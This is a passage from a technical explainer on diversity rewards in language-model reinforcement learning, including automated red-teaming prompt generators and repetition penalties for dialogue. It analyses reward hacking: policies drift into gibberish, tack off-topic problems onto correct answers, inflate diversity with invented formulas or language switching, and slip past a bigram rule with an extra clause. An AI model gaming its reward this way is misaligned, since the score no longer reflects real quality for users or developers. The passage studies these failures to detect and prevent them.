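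The fivefold jump for Turkish is hard to believe. When the researchers raised the weight of the Self-BLEU reward from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered COMET's to 0.3, MTLD dropped from 1,086 to 182, although the ratio of distinct words to total words stayed at 0.46. Each setting had only one training run, so either the measure or the training may be unstable. At a weight of 0.6, quality clearly suffered, with BLEU down to 3.3.

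Both rewards encouraged differences among several translations of one sentence, but in the evaluation the model produced only one translation per sentence, always choosing the most probable token. The scores therefore show that the model used a wider vocabulary across the whole test set, but not whether it would produce different translations if asked for several versions of the same sentence.

### Comparing with an archive

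With an archive, the training program compares each new output with stored outputs instead of with the others in its group, and later adds the new outputs to the archive. The same text can therefore earn a high reward at step 10 and a low one at step 1,000.

Later archive methods build on the experiment by Hong and colleagues, who trained a model to write test prompts for another model. With their weights, the reward was

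effectiveness − Self-BLEU − cosine similarity + 0.01 × entropy bonus − 0.001 × KL penalty

Effectiveness is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the other model's reply is toxic. Self-BLEU and cosine similarity compare the new prompt with every prompt the policy has written since training began. The entropy bonus is the negative logarithm of the prompt's probability under the policy, so less probable prompts receive a larger bonus. Both similarity terms have the same range and weight as effectiveness, so the penalties for a very repetitive prompt can exceed its reward for eliciting a toxic reply.

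Hong and colleagues used PPO to train the policy, which was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In their first experiment, the policy continued the opening words of film reviews, and the target was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on such reviews. Each method produced 100,000 outputs in each of three runs. With the archive terms, the policy found about as many effective prompts as ordinary reinforcement learning, and those prompts were much more diverse in wording and meaning. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the archive terms increased both diversity and effectiveness. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective prompts are harder to find for these models, so a policy that keeps exploring has an advantage.

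They also trained the policy against Llama-2-7b-chat, whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts, and found 196 prompts that produced replies the classifier labelled toxic. Some of the published examples are harmless questions with odd but inoffensive replies, so the count probably includes classifier errors.

Hong and colleagues then tested the parts separately on the film reviews. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised diversity of meaning but not of wording. Adding the Self-BLEU term raised both, and using all three terms gave the most diversity with similar effectiveness. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 without the archive terms gave less diversity than using them at 0.7. A stronger KL penalty increased diversity but made the prompts less effective. Entropy, temperature and the KL penalty don't take earlier outputs into account, so a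 policy can still keep producing the same few prompts.

### How a growing archive dilutes the penalty

The formula that Hong and colleagues print adds up the cosine similarities over the whole archive, which would eventually swamp every other term. They also describe the term as lying between 0 and 1, which fits an average better, and later researchers treat it as one. For vectors of length 1, this average has a simple form. If u is the vector of the new output and v₁ to vₜ are the vectors in the archive, then

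average of u · vᵢ = u · (average of vᵢ)

A program can therefore replace the archive with a single mean vector and a count of the outputs so far, which makes the average very cheap. But it also means that the penalty only pushes outputs away from one direction, and in a large archive one more output hardly changes that direction. If a text has an average similarity of a to t earlier outputs, adding an exact copy of it to the archive raises the average by

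(1 − a) ÷ (t + 1)

If a text's average similarity to an archive of 1,000 outputs is 0.2, adding one copy of it raises the average to 0.2008, and the policy has to repeat the text 143 times before the average reaches 0.3. With 100,000 outputs, it takes more than 14,000 repetitions. A policy that finds one unusual text can thus collect nearly the full diversity reward for it repeatedly.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the same decline and call the result novelty stagnation. When they plotted the outputs of Hong's method, the average output drifted mainly in one direction, as the geometry suggests. Self-BLEU doesn't weaken in this way, because a single earlier copy of a text matches all of its n-grams, but its penalty on new sentences grows as the archive does.

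Zhao and colleagues replace the average over the archive with an average over each output's 16 nearest neighbours in it. Suppose a new text has an average similarity of 0.5 to its 16 nearest neighbours. Once the archive contains 16 copies of the text, those copies are its nearest neighbours, so the penalty rises from 0.5 to 1 regardless of the archive's size.

This method has to store every output's vector. In the main experiments, each run produced 256 outputs at each of 2,000 steps, or 512,000 in total. At 384 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the vectors take up about 0.8 gigabytes. An exhaustive search at the last step takes about 131 million comparisons, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second.

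DiveR-CT also treats effectiveness and readability as thresholds to reach rather than scores to maximise, so comparing the complete methods doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. The semantic Vendi score estimates how many effectively different texts a sample contains, apparently as a share of its 1,000 texts. DiveR-CT scored 0.110 and Hong's method scored 0.076, both with success rates of about 87%. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.010.

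The next table compares three versions that differ only in their choice of neighbours. All three had success rates between 68% and 69%. Higher numbers in the table mean more diversity.

| Outputs compared for meaning | Self-BLEU diversity | Mean cosine distance | Semantic Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| 16 nearest | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| 1 nearest | 0.837 | 0.388 | 0.113 |

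The whole-archive version has the highest mean distance, which is the quantity it rewards. The 16-neighbour version has the best Vendi score, but its lead of 0.006 is smaller than the standard error of either score. When Zhao and colleagues added the 16-neighbour reward to Hong's method, the Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at a similar success rate. The dilution follows mathematically, but its measured effect on diversity across half a million outputs was modest, perhaps because the Self-BLEU term still penalised exact repeats.

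Keeping only a window of recent batches would also limit the dilution, though Zhao and colleagues keep the whole history, so their results don't test this. In a window of ten batches, a full batch of copies raises the average similarity from 0.2 to 0.28, compared with 0.2008 in an archive of 1,000 batches. A window also caps memory use. However, the policy can return to an old answer once the last copy has left the window, and might spend the whole run cycling through a few answers.

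Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, change both the contents of the archive and the shape of the penalty. They train three models in turn, one that writes test prompts, one that replies and one that judges the replies. The archive stores only prompts that succeeded, so a failed attempt doesn't count against similar prompts later. The penalty is

2 × (e^(k × Self-BLEU) − 1) + 4 × (e^(k × cosine similarity) − 1), with k = ln(11/6), or about 0.61

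If both similarities lie between 0 and 1, the penalty ranges from 0 to 5. When both are 0.5, it is 2.1, whereas a linear penalty with the same end points would be 2.5. The exponential therefore penalises moderate similarity slightly less but is otherwise close to linear. The printed definitions put a minus sign before both similarities, which would reward repetition, but the accompanying text describes a penalty that grows with similarity. The cosine part is still an average over the archive, so it also becomes diluted as the archive grows, though more slowly because failed prompts are left out.

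Tan and colleagues measured the diversity of 1,000 outputs from the prompt-writing model on a scale on which higher is more diverse.

| Models in training | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All three in turn | 0.588 | 0.514 |
| Prompt writer only | 0.156 | 0.004 |

The penalty helped in both cases, but training the other models helped far more. This is likely because the replying model learned to resist familiar prompts, which removed their reward without any similarity measure.

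### A moving target

When new outputs are compared with an archive of past outputs, a good output loses reward because the policy has found it before. Suppose navy and azure are equally good answers and each loses reward in proportion to its share of the archive. The policy does best by giving whichever is rarer in the archive, so it answers azure until azure outnumbers navy, switches to navy, and later switches back. The archive approaches an even split, but the policy may be giving only one answer at any given moment, so a hundred samples from the final policy might all be the same colour.

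Real updates are gradual, so a policy may settle on a mixture instead. But the example shows why the published diversity figures need careful interpretation. Hong and colleagues sampled from all the effective prompts that the policy wrote during training, and Zhao and colleagues also evaluated the outputs of the whole run. This is reasonable for safety testing, where the policy is only a means of collecting useful prompts. Users of a writing assistant, however, see only the final policy's outputs, and neither study shows that those were varied. Tan and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because they sampled from the model as it stood in its fourth round of training.

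Penalising similarity to an archive can also leave the policy without good answers that are still new. Suppose a familiar answer has a quality of 1 and a similarity penalty of 1, for a total reward of 0. A new answer with a quality of only 0.3 and a penalty of 0.2 has a reward of 0.1, so the policy learns to prefer the worse answer. The pressure to do so grows as more of the good answers enter the archive. With a group penalty, the comparison set is replaced at every step, so a policy that divides its responses among several good answers can keep earning the same reward throughout training.

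## Penalising overlap with earlier turns

Comparing replies within a group won't stop the innkeeper in the earlier example from offering ale at every turn, because the replies can differ from one another and still all repeat earlier turns. The training program has to compare each reply with what the model has already told the same user. This set is small, often a few dozen sentences, but it contains things the model may have good reason to repeat, such as a name, a price or a promise.

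The idea predates today's large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Jiwei Li and colleagues trained a dialogue model with a reward that included a penalty for similarity between a speaker's consecutive turns.

### Why conversations become repetitive

Language models repeat themselves across turns partly because their earlier replies are part of the text they continue. They learn from text in which names and phrases recur, so a phrase usually becomes more likely once it has appeared in the context, and each repetition adds another copy.

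A policy that concentrates its probability on a few replies would repeat itself even without this influence. Let q(y) be the probability of reply y. Two independent draws are both y with probability q(y)², so the chance that they match is

P(match) = Σ q(y)² = average of q(Y), where Y is a reply drawn from q

The entropy H is minus the average of ln q(Y), and its unit is the nat. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

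ln P(match) ≥ average of ln q(Y) = −H, and so P(match) ≥ exp(−H)

If the entropy H is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, two draws match at least half the time, and exactly half the time if the policy chooses between two equally likely replies. If the policy answers navy 90% of the time and azure 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats, the lower bound is 72% and the true chance of a match is 82%.

The bound is weak for the exact wording of long replies because their entropy is high. At 10 nats, it guarantees only that the probability of a match is at least about 1 in 22,000. It is more useful for a single feature of a reply, such as which drink the innkeeper offers, and the same derivation applies to that feature's distribution.

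*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to explain why models trained on single attempts repeat their mistakes. The proof assumes that the policy draws every reply from the same distribution, whatever came before, but in a real conversation the second reply depends on the first. A policy that copies from its context can repeat itself more often than the bound requires. One that always answers navy first and azure second never repeats itself, even though its entropy is zero at each turn. Penalising overlap with earlier turns can therefore reduce repetition without making individual replies more random.

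Liu and colleagues found that repetition was very common. They trained a model on single attempts at mathematics problems, then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. They also compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were new fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in one 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

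Their remedy trains the model over several attempts and subtracts a penalty:

penalty = λ × (1 − number of different answers ÷ number of turns)

Five attempts with only two different answers receive a penalty of 0.6λ. The share of answers that weren't repeats rose from 80% to over 90% during training, but some of this rise may have come from the reward for eventually finding the correct answer. Unlike in most conversations, repeating an answer is never useful in this task, because the exchange ends as soon as the model is right.

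### A rule for role-playing

Gan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, describe models that play game characters, developed at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. After supervised fine-tuning, the models sometimes copied text verbatim from earlier in the conversation. The researchers then used GRPO with a reward that includes the following rule:

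1. Split the new reply and all the character's earlier replies into sentences, at sentence-ending punctuation, semicolons and line breaks.
2. Discard sentences shorter than five characters.
3. Remove the spaces from each remaining sentence, convert it to lower case and list its different character bigrams.
4. Compute the Jaccard similarity between every sentence of the new reply and every earlier sentence.
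5. Take the highest similarity. The diversity reward is 0 if it is above 0.4, and 1 otherwise.

If the new reply or the history has no sentences left after step 2, the diversity reward is 1. The final reward is the minimum of this reward and two others, all of which are either 0 or 1, so a single copied sentence makes the final reward 0. One of the other two rewards is for correct formatting, and the other is for including between 1 and 100 characters of speech, not counting descriptions of actions.

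These settings suit Chinese, where two characters often form a word. Many Chinese idioms have four characters, so they fall below the minimum length when they stand alone. In English, pairs of letters carry much less information, and unrelated sentences share more of them.

The rule is easy to evade because it doesn't split sentences at commas. If a copied sentence has 30 distinct bigrams and the policy adds a comma and a clause with 45 new ones, the similarity is 30/75, or exactly 0.4, so the reply passes even though it contains the whole earlier sentence.

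No published result measures the effect of this rule alone. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after reinforcement learning with all three rewards, for models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The general test uses a broad set of characters, and the game test uses characters from the game's world.

| Model and test | Diversity | Suitable length | Language quality | Recall of earlier facts |
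|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general | 85.2 → 94.9 | 81.8 → 98.5 | 94.7 → 96.5 | 82.4 → 80.5 |
| 4B, general | 85.2 → 93.4 | 68.6 → 92.1 | 90.0 → 92.6 | 73.2 → 67.5 |
| 8B, game | 88.1 → 98.0 | 77.3 → 100.0 | 97.6 → 98.8 | 75.0 → 68.8 |
| 4B, game | 84.9 → 95.9 | 81.4 → 100.0 | 97.4 → 97.3 | 56.3 → 60.7 |

The length reward may account for some of the gain in diversity, since a shorter reply has fewer sentences that could match an earlier one. The diversity score is also nearly the same measure as the diversity reward, because both use the highest bigram similarity. The score gives full marks for a similarity up to 0.4 and none from 0.6. Its rise therefore shows that training improved the measure it rewarded, but not that players found the characters less repetitive.

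Language quality showed no sign of decline, but recall of earlier facts fell in three of the four comparisons. Gan and colleagues don't attribute this to the diversity rule, and the scores are noisy. For the 8B model in the game test, recall after reinforcement learning had a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs. The decline is still worth testing further, because recalling a fact often means repeating it, and the rule penalises overlap with earlier turns.

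### When the user needs a repetition

Suppose a player reserves a room and the innkeeper replies, "Your booking code is KT4821". Four turns later, the player asks for the code again. The next table applies the rule to four possible replies, assuming they resemble nothing else in the innkeeper's earlier turns.

| Reply | Highest similarity | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is KT4821" | 11/25 = 0.44 | 0 |
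| "The code is KT9357" | 7/29 = 0.24 | 1 |
| "KT4821" | 5/22 = 0.23 | 1 |
| "I told you already" | 2/33 = 0.06 | 1 |

The correct sentence scores zero, while the same sentence with a wrong code gets full marks. If these four replies formed a group and all met the format and length requirements, the correct sentence would have an advantage of −0.75 and each of the others +0.25, before division by the standard deviation. None of the three rewards measures factual accuracy, so the update would make the wrong code more likely.

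The policy could avoid the penalty honestly by giving only the code or by rewording the sentence, but neither works for a quotation. If the player asks to hear a line of a poem again, the correct reply has a similarity of 1. The rule can also penalise a character for reusing the common phrases and special reactions to particular words that KuaiRP includes in its character descriptions.

The simplest exemption is to remove names, numbers and codes before comparing sentences. In the example, this lowers the similarity to 5/19, or 0.26, for both the correct and the wrong code. Both then pass, so the wrong code no longer has an advantage. Exempting quotations is riskier, because the policy could avoid the penalty by putting quotation marks around any sentence it reuses.

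A better exemption would depend on the user's request. When the user asks for something again, the program could give every reply in the group the same diversity reward, so that the reward has no effect on that turn. A list of words such as "again" and "repeat" would miss some of these requests, such as "Which room was it?" A language model acting as judge would catch more of them, but would need more compute. A separate check would still have to confirm that the repeated information is correct.

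Real conversations contain a lot of repetition. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model called UserLM-2.0 to play the user in conversations with an AI assistant. They divided each user's task into separate pieces of information, called subgoals. Real users repeated 38.8% of their subgoals within a conversation, and 33.3% of their turns only repeated information they had already given.

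Gul and colleagues therefore penalise verbatim repetition rather than every restatement of information. Their quality reward is 0 if the simulated user repeats an earlier turn verbatim, copies the task description verbatim or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. A program first checks for the two kinds of copying, and a language model then judges any conversation that passes. The quality reward multiplies the sum of the other rewards, which cover completeness, natural behaviour and ending the conversation at the right time.

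UserLM-2.0 repeated 39.0% of its subgoals, and 33.0% of its turns only repeated information, almost the same as real users. These figures were 40.2% and 31.8% before reinforcement learning, so training mostly preserved this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was prompted rather than trained to act as a user, repeated 52.4% of its subgoals. SFTUser-14B, another trained simulator, repeated only 16.7%. Repeating too little is also an error if the aim is a realistic user, but a measure that always gives higher scores to less repetition would rank SFTUser-14B first.

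The share of simulated conversations that passed the quality check rose from 75.9% to 89.8% with reinforcement learning. No comparison removes the quality reward, so its contribution is unknown. About 12% of real conversations also failed the check, so a perfect score would be the wrong target. The check covers three faults, so this failure rate doesn't show how often the judge objected to repetition.

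The effect of an overlap penalty also depends on whether it compares the reply with the user's words. *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity, 2025) penalises the share of a reply's n-grams that occur anywhere in the conversation so far, including the user's messages. If a customer asks for "a table for two on Friday at seven", a restaurant's assistant should confirm those details, but this penalty discourages it from repeating them. KuaiRP's rule compares a reply only with the character's own earlier replies, so it does not penalise the first confirmation.

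### Maximum or mean, all turns or the last

An average over sentence pairs would have the same dilution problem as an average over an archive. If a three-sentence reply copies one of 60 earlier sentences and the other 179 pairs have a similarity of 0.05, the mean is 0.055, while the maximum, which KuaiRP uses, is 1.

But taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If each pair of unrelated sentences had one chance in a thousand of exceeding the threshold, and the pairs were independent, a three-sentence reply would fail by accident 0.9% of the time with three earlier sentences and 16% of the time with 60. The maximum is also the same for a reply with one copied sentence and a reply copied in full.

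Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), in *SimPOTrans*, use a milder penalty for a model that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. During training, the model receives the speech in two-second chunks and writes a piece of the translation after each one, so every chunk is a turn. The most frequent error was repeating content from the preceding turn. For each pair of neighbouring segments, the program computes

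overlap = n-grams of the new segment that also occur in the preceding one ÷ n-grams of the new segment

It subtracts 0.65 from each overlap, sets negative results to zero and averages over all neighbouring pairs. The next table compares the two approaches for conversations of ten one-sentence turns. The sentences share no n-grams apart from the repetitions described.

| Conversation | Highest similarity to any earlier turn | Mean excess between neighbours |
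|---|---|---|
| One turn copies the turn before it | That turn gets 0 | 0.039 |
| One turn copies an older turn | That turn gets 0 | 0 |
| The model alternates between two replies | Turns 3 to 10 get 0 | 0 |

Comparing only neighbouring turns misses the last two patterns. It would not catch an innkeeper who alternates between offering ale and offering stew. It makes more sense for translation, which may have to repeat a technical term that the speaker uses throughout a talk, but where copying the segment just written is usually a mistake.

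The overlap score also depends on the denominator. The reply "KT4821" had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 to the innkeeper's original sentence because that sentence was much longer. Under the SimPOTrans formula with character bigrams, its overlap would be 1 because all its bigrams occur in the earlier sentence. This formula is better at detecting short passages copied from longer texts, but it also penalises short, correct answers more often.

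SimPOTrans gives the penalty a weight of 0.05 in the total reward. The penalty lowers the reward by 0.002 if one segment in ten is copied, and by only 0.0175 if every segment copies the one before it, while the translation quality score can reach 1. The penalty therefore matters mainly when translations in the same group have nearly equal quality scores. The quality score, which covers the complete translation, probably also falls when text appears twice.

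Tan, Ouchi and Sakti tested the penalty separately from a reward for following the speaker's word order. They report that the penalty improved translation quality more consistently across different delays than the reward did, and that using both worked best. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for KuaiRP's rule, but it comes from a task where repeating the preceding segment is almost always wrong.

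### Which turn bears the penalty

If the innkeeper offers ale in turn 2 and again in turn 5, only turn 5 should change. KuaiRP's formula penalises only turn 5 because it scores one reply against a given history. In SimPOTrans, the penalty applies to the whole translation, and GRPO gives every segment the same advantage. If the fifth of ten segments is a copy, the penalty therefore makes the other nine less likely too, even if they are good. This error tends to average out over many samples, because good segments also occur in translations without a copy, but it makes the learning signal noisier.

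The user simulator has the same problem more severely. If one turn repeats an earlier turn verbatim, the whole conversation gets zero reward, even though up to five other turns may have been fine.

Kiruluta and colleagues calculate a separate reward for each turn. Each turn's advantage is based on the weighted sum of its own reward and all later ones, minus a second network's estimate of that sum. A penalty in turn 5 therefore lowers the advantages of turns 1 to 5 only. Their full method improved coherence by 2% and consistency by 3% over their single-turn version, but it also rewards certain patterns of attention, so these gains don't measure the effect of the repetition penalty alone.

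Penalising earlier turns makes sense when they caused the repetition. For example, if the innkeeper gives the booking code in a confusing way, the player has to ask again and the innkeeper has to repeat it. But the same penalty could teach the policy to withhold information, since withholding the code also avoids repetition. For verbatim copying, it is safer to penalise only the turn that contains the copy.

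### Repetition within one response

A response can also repeat itself, for example by generating the same sentence over and over. KuaiRP's rule doesn't detect this because it compares a new reply only with earlier replies. If a sentence appears twice in the new reply but nowhere in the history, the diversity reward is still 1, and only the length limit restricts the repetition.

The usual measure is the share of a response's n-grams that repeat earlier ones. An earlier version of the method by Kiruluta and colleagues penalised this share in single responses. In mathematics, even correct work contains repeats. For example, the solution "2x + 3 = 7, so 2x + 3 − 3 = 7 − 3, so 2x = 4" has 17 runs of three items, if each number, symbol and word counts as one item, 2x is a single item and commas are ignored. Two of these runs ("2x + 3" and "3 = 7") occur twice, so 12% of the runs are repeats. Longer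 derivations repeat the same expressions over many steps, so a strong penalty would encourage the policy to skip steps or rename variables.

A reward for shorter responses can reduce redundant text without counting repeated phrases. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) store the length of the shortest correct solution found so far for each training problem, and give a bonus to correct solutions that are shorter still. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, adding the length reward reduced the average response from 5,674 tokens to 3,937 and average accuracy from 66.0% to 62.2%. A length reward discourages useful checks of the working as much as pointless restatements, so the 3.8-point drop doesn't show how a penalty on repeated phrases would affect accuracy.

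## How gibberish earns a diversity reward

The comparison set for a diversity reward, whether a group, an archive or a conversation history, holds at most a few hundred thousand texts, a tiny fraction of the texts a model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. If a fluent writer had 20 sensible choices for each token, about 10²⁶ of those strings would be coherent, or one in 10⁶⁸. Even with 1,000 sensible choices per token, the share would be one in 10³⁴. Nearly all the texts that differ from the comparison set are therefore gibberish. A diversity term measures only the difference, so it can give a new idea and a string of noise the same score.

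Gibberish also stays new for much longer than a good answer. Two strings of 20 words, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, have about one chance in 280,000 of sharing a bigram. Even if an archive held half a million such strings, only about 9% of a new string's bigrams would already be in it. "Azure", by contrast, loses diversity reward as soon as a second response in the group gives the same answer. Embeddings may limit the reward for gibberish somewhat better, because an embedding model might place many kinds of nonsense close together, but the first nonsensical response in a group would still be far from the fluent ones.

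The algorithm can reinforce only what the policy samples, and at the start of training the policy almost never produces gibberish, but it can get there in small steps. Sampling occasionally draws an unlikely token, which makes the response slightly less like the others in its group and earns it slightly more diversity reward. The update then makes that token more likely. Later groups contain more unlikely tokens, and a response with two of them earns more than a response with one. A high sampling temperature gives the algorithm more unlikely tokens to reinforce.

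### When nonsense outscores a good answer

Suppose the reward is quality plus λ times the diversity term. A fluent response that repeats a familiar answer has a quality of 0.8 and a diversity of 0.1. A word salad, a string of unrelated words, has a quality of 0.2 and a diversity of 0.9. Their rewards are

fluent repeat: 0.8 + 0.1λ

word salad: 0.2 + 0.9λ

The word salad earns a higher total reward than a fluent repeat when its extra diversity reward, 0.8λ, exceeds the 0.6 it loses on quality, which happens when λ is above 0.75. In a group of seven fluent repeats and one word salad, quality alone gives the salad an advantage of −0.525 and each repeat +0.075, before any division by the standard deviation. At λ = 1, the salad's advantage is +0.175 and each repeat's is −0.025, so the update moves the policy towards nonsense.

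A fluent response with a new answer would change the outcome. If its quality and diversity are both 0.8, the word salad scores higher only when λ exceeds 6. Gibberish is therefore most dangerous when a prompt has few good answers or when the policy hasn't sampled them.

The 0.75 threshold also depends on the scale of the quality score, which varies between scorers. Li and colleagues warn that adding two rewards with different scales can let one dominate. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments but list the need to tune them as a limitation, because the right weights can depend on the model and the task.

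### What the KL penalty can prevent

Researchers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy's language natural. Hong and colleagues describe avoiding gibberish as its purpose in red-teaming, the practice of searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. The penalty charges each response β times its log-ratio, which is the natural logarithm of

probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference model

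Suppose the fluent repeat has a log-ratio of 6 nats and the word salad has one of 150. A 30-token salad would reach 150 if the policy had made each token about 148 times as likely as the reference model does, since that adds 5 nats per token. The salad now wins only if

0.2 + 0.9λ − 150β > 0.8 + 0.1λ − 6β, or λ > 0.75 + 180β

The threshold rises from 0.75 to 2.55 at β = 0.01, but only to about 0.93 at β = 0.001, the value used in the red-teaming experiment.

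This example assumes that the policy has learned one particular word salad, which the reference model would almost never write. A diversity term rewards writing a different one each time, and the penalty for departing from the reference model is then much smaller. Suppose the reference model gives all word salads together a probability of one in a million. If the policy writes only word salads, in the same proportions as the reference model, each one is a million times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so its log-ratio is only 13.8 nats.

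| What the policy writes | Log-ratio | Threshold for λ at β = 0.01 | Threshold for λ at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word salad every time | 150 nats | 2.55 | 0.93 |
| A new word salad every time | 13.8 nats | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The penalty is also zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. A word salad that the policy samples at that point has a log-ratio of zero, so the threshold is still 0.75. The penalty grows only as the policy makes such texts more likely, so it can limit the drift but doesn't prevent it from starting.

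A larger β would suppress more of the nonsense, but it would also suppress good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The penalty depends on how much more likely a text has become, so a coherent idea that the reference model would produce one time in a million is penalized for the same 13.8 nats as the word salads.

The penalty is weakest against text that is fluent but irrelevant. Suppose that after a correct answer the reference model stops 99.9% of the time and continues with another topic the rest of the time. A policy that always continues diverges from the reference by ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, at that decision. If every later token has the same probability under both models, the divergence doesn't grow, so at β = 0.01 the penalty for the whole digression is 0.07, whatever its length.

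In red-teaming, the quality score may not penalize incoherent prompts at all. Hong and colleagues scored the toxicity of the other model's reply and had no separate measure of whether the prompt made sense. One of the prompts they publish reads "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?" This is far from word salad, but it is hard to say what it means.

### A correct answer followed by another problem

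When Chen and colleagues trained a policy on GSM8K with DQO, their determinant method, it added unrelated material to correct solutions. The quality reward in this run checked only the final answer.

In their example, the problem is to find how many coins Gretchen has if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins. The response correctly calculates that she has 40 silver coins and 110 coins in total. It then continues with a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and the start of a solution. Chen and colleagues describe such endings as random or irrelevant, though this one is fluent mathematics and therefore off-topic rather than gibberish.

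The unrelated problem doesn't lower the quality score, because the checker has already found 110, but it can add a lot of diversity. Correct solutions to an easy problem are very similar, so their embeddings point in almost the same direction. With four identical vectors, DQO's diversity term for each response is log(5/4), or 0.22. If a different ending in each response made the vectors perpendicular, the term would rise to log 2, or 0.69. Real endings would raise it less, since every response still contains the Gretchen solution, but even a small increase would add to the reward.

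As a remedy, the researchers multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, hoping that only responses close in meaning to the prompt would earn much of the reward. The policy adapted by ending its responses with text that resembled the prompt. For example, one prompt asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks in five days at the office. The response correctly answered five hours, then made up and solved another problem about Bobby's dog, which needs a two-minute walk for every meal.

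The new problem has the same main character, unit of time and style of question as the prompt, which keeps the similarity high. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in subject, not whether a passage helps answer the question. Responses can also stay close to the prompt while differing from each other, because two responses can each have a similarity of 0.71 to the prompt and still be perpendicular to each other. One response could add a problem about Bobby's dog and another a problem about his commute.

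The problem disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model, which scores the whole response. An unrelated second problem can then lower the score even if the first answer is correct. With this reward, DQO solved 76.3% of the problems on a single attempt and 91.2% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for plain GRPO. Developers usually choose an answer check for mathematics to avoid needing a reward model, and the researchers list the need for one as a limitation of their method.

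The weight of the diversity term still matters even with a reward model. With the diversity term at double weight, scaling the identity matrix in the determinant down to a tenth lowered single-attempt accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%, while the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, also found that a larger reward model from the same family scores random tokens far below good answers, but that reinforcement learning can find gibberish that scores higher than good answers.

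### Rewarding variety in wrong answers

In the Gretchen example, the policy still had to solve the problem. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when wrong answers also earn a diversity reward in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They trained models on mathematics with GRPO, using eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They measured diversity within each group of responses in two ways: by BLEU overlap between responses and by the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

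When all responses, or only wrong ones, received the diversity reward, the responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy remained poor. Of the four versions, only the one that gave the diversity reward just to correct responses avoided the drop in accuracy.

Under the formula measure, a response can increase its diversity by getting longer. If a response contains four formulas and all of them appear elsewhere in the group, its diversity is zero. If it adds twelve invented formulas, its diversity becomes 12/16, or 0.75. A length penalty reduces the benefit of adding formulas, but the policy can still replace useful formulas with unusual ones. On a problem that no response in the group solves, every correctness reward is zero, so differences in diversity alone determine which responses the update favours. Hu and colleagues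 give a similar explanation, that diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems.

They also offer a proof that their diversity reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. They use a standard technique called potential-based reward shaping, in which the reward for each token is the change in diversity it causes. Over a whole response, these changes add up to the diversity of the finished text. For responses of finite length, the usual guarantee requires the potential, which here is diversity, to end at a fixed value such as zero. The final diversity varies between responses, so two equally correct ones can receive different totals, and with a large enough λ a varied wrong answer can outscore a familiar correct one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the behaviour seen in the experiment.

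### From obvious failures to hidden ones

*Forty Shades of Blue* warns that a policy trained only for diversity can produce responses that are irrelevant, malformed, verbose or only superficially different. The table lists the failures from easiest to hardest to notice.

| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Word salad | Sentences that a reader can't parse | Compare the log-probability of the outputs under the reference model with that of its own outputs |
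| Language switching | Words or characters from a language that the prompt doesn't call for | Run a language-identification program on each sentence |
| Padding | Longer responses with no gain in quality | Measure diversity again after cutting responses to equal length |
| Off-topic content | Fluent passages that answer a different question | Mark every passage that a reader could delete without losing part of the answer |
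| Superficial rewording | More varied wording but no more distinct answers | Count distinct answers with human readers or an equivalence classifier |

A reader can recognise gibberish from a single output, but a program that averages log-probability over a long response can miss a small amount of it. Suppose ordinary tokens average a log-probability of −1 nat and a 500-token response contains five random tokens at −12. The response's average falls only from −1 to −1.11, but the average of a 20-token passage containing all five falls to −3.75. The program should therefore check the passage with the lowest average in each response as well as the overall average.

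Language switching is just as easy to detect when the new language uses another script. Training can encourage it because a translated solution shares almost no words with the original but reaches the same answer, so it earns full reward from both a lexical diversity term and a program that checks the answer. The test should examine individual sentences, since an English response with one sentence in Chinese is still mostly English. The test will raise false alarms on translation tasks and quotations.

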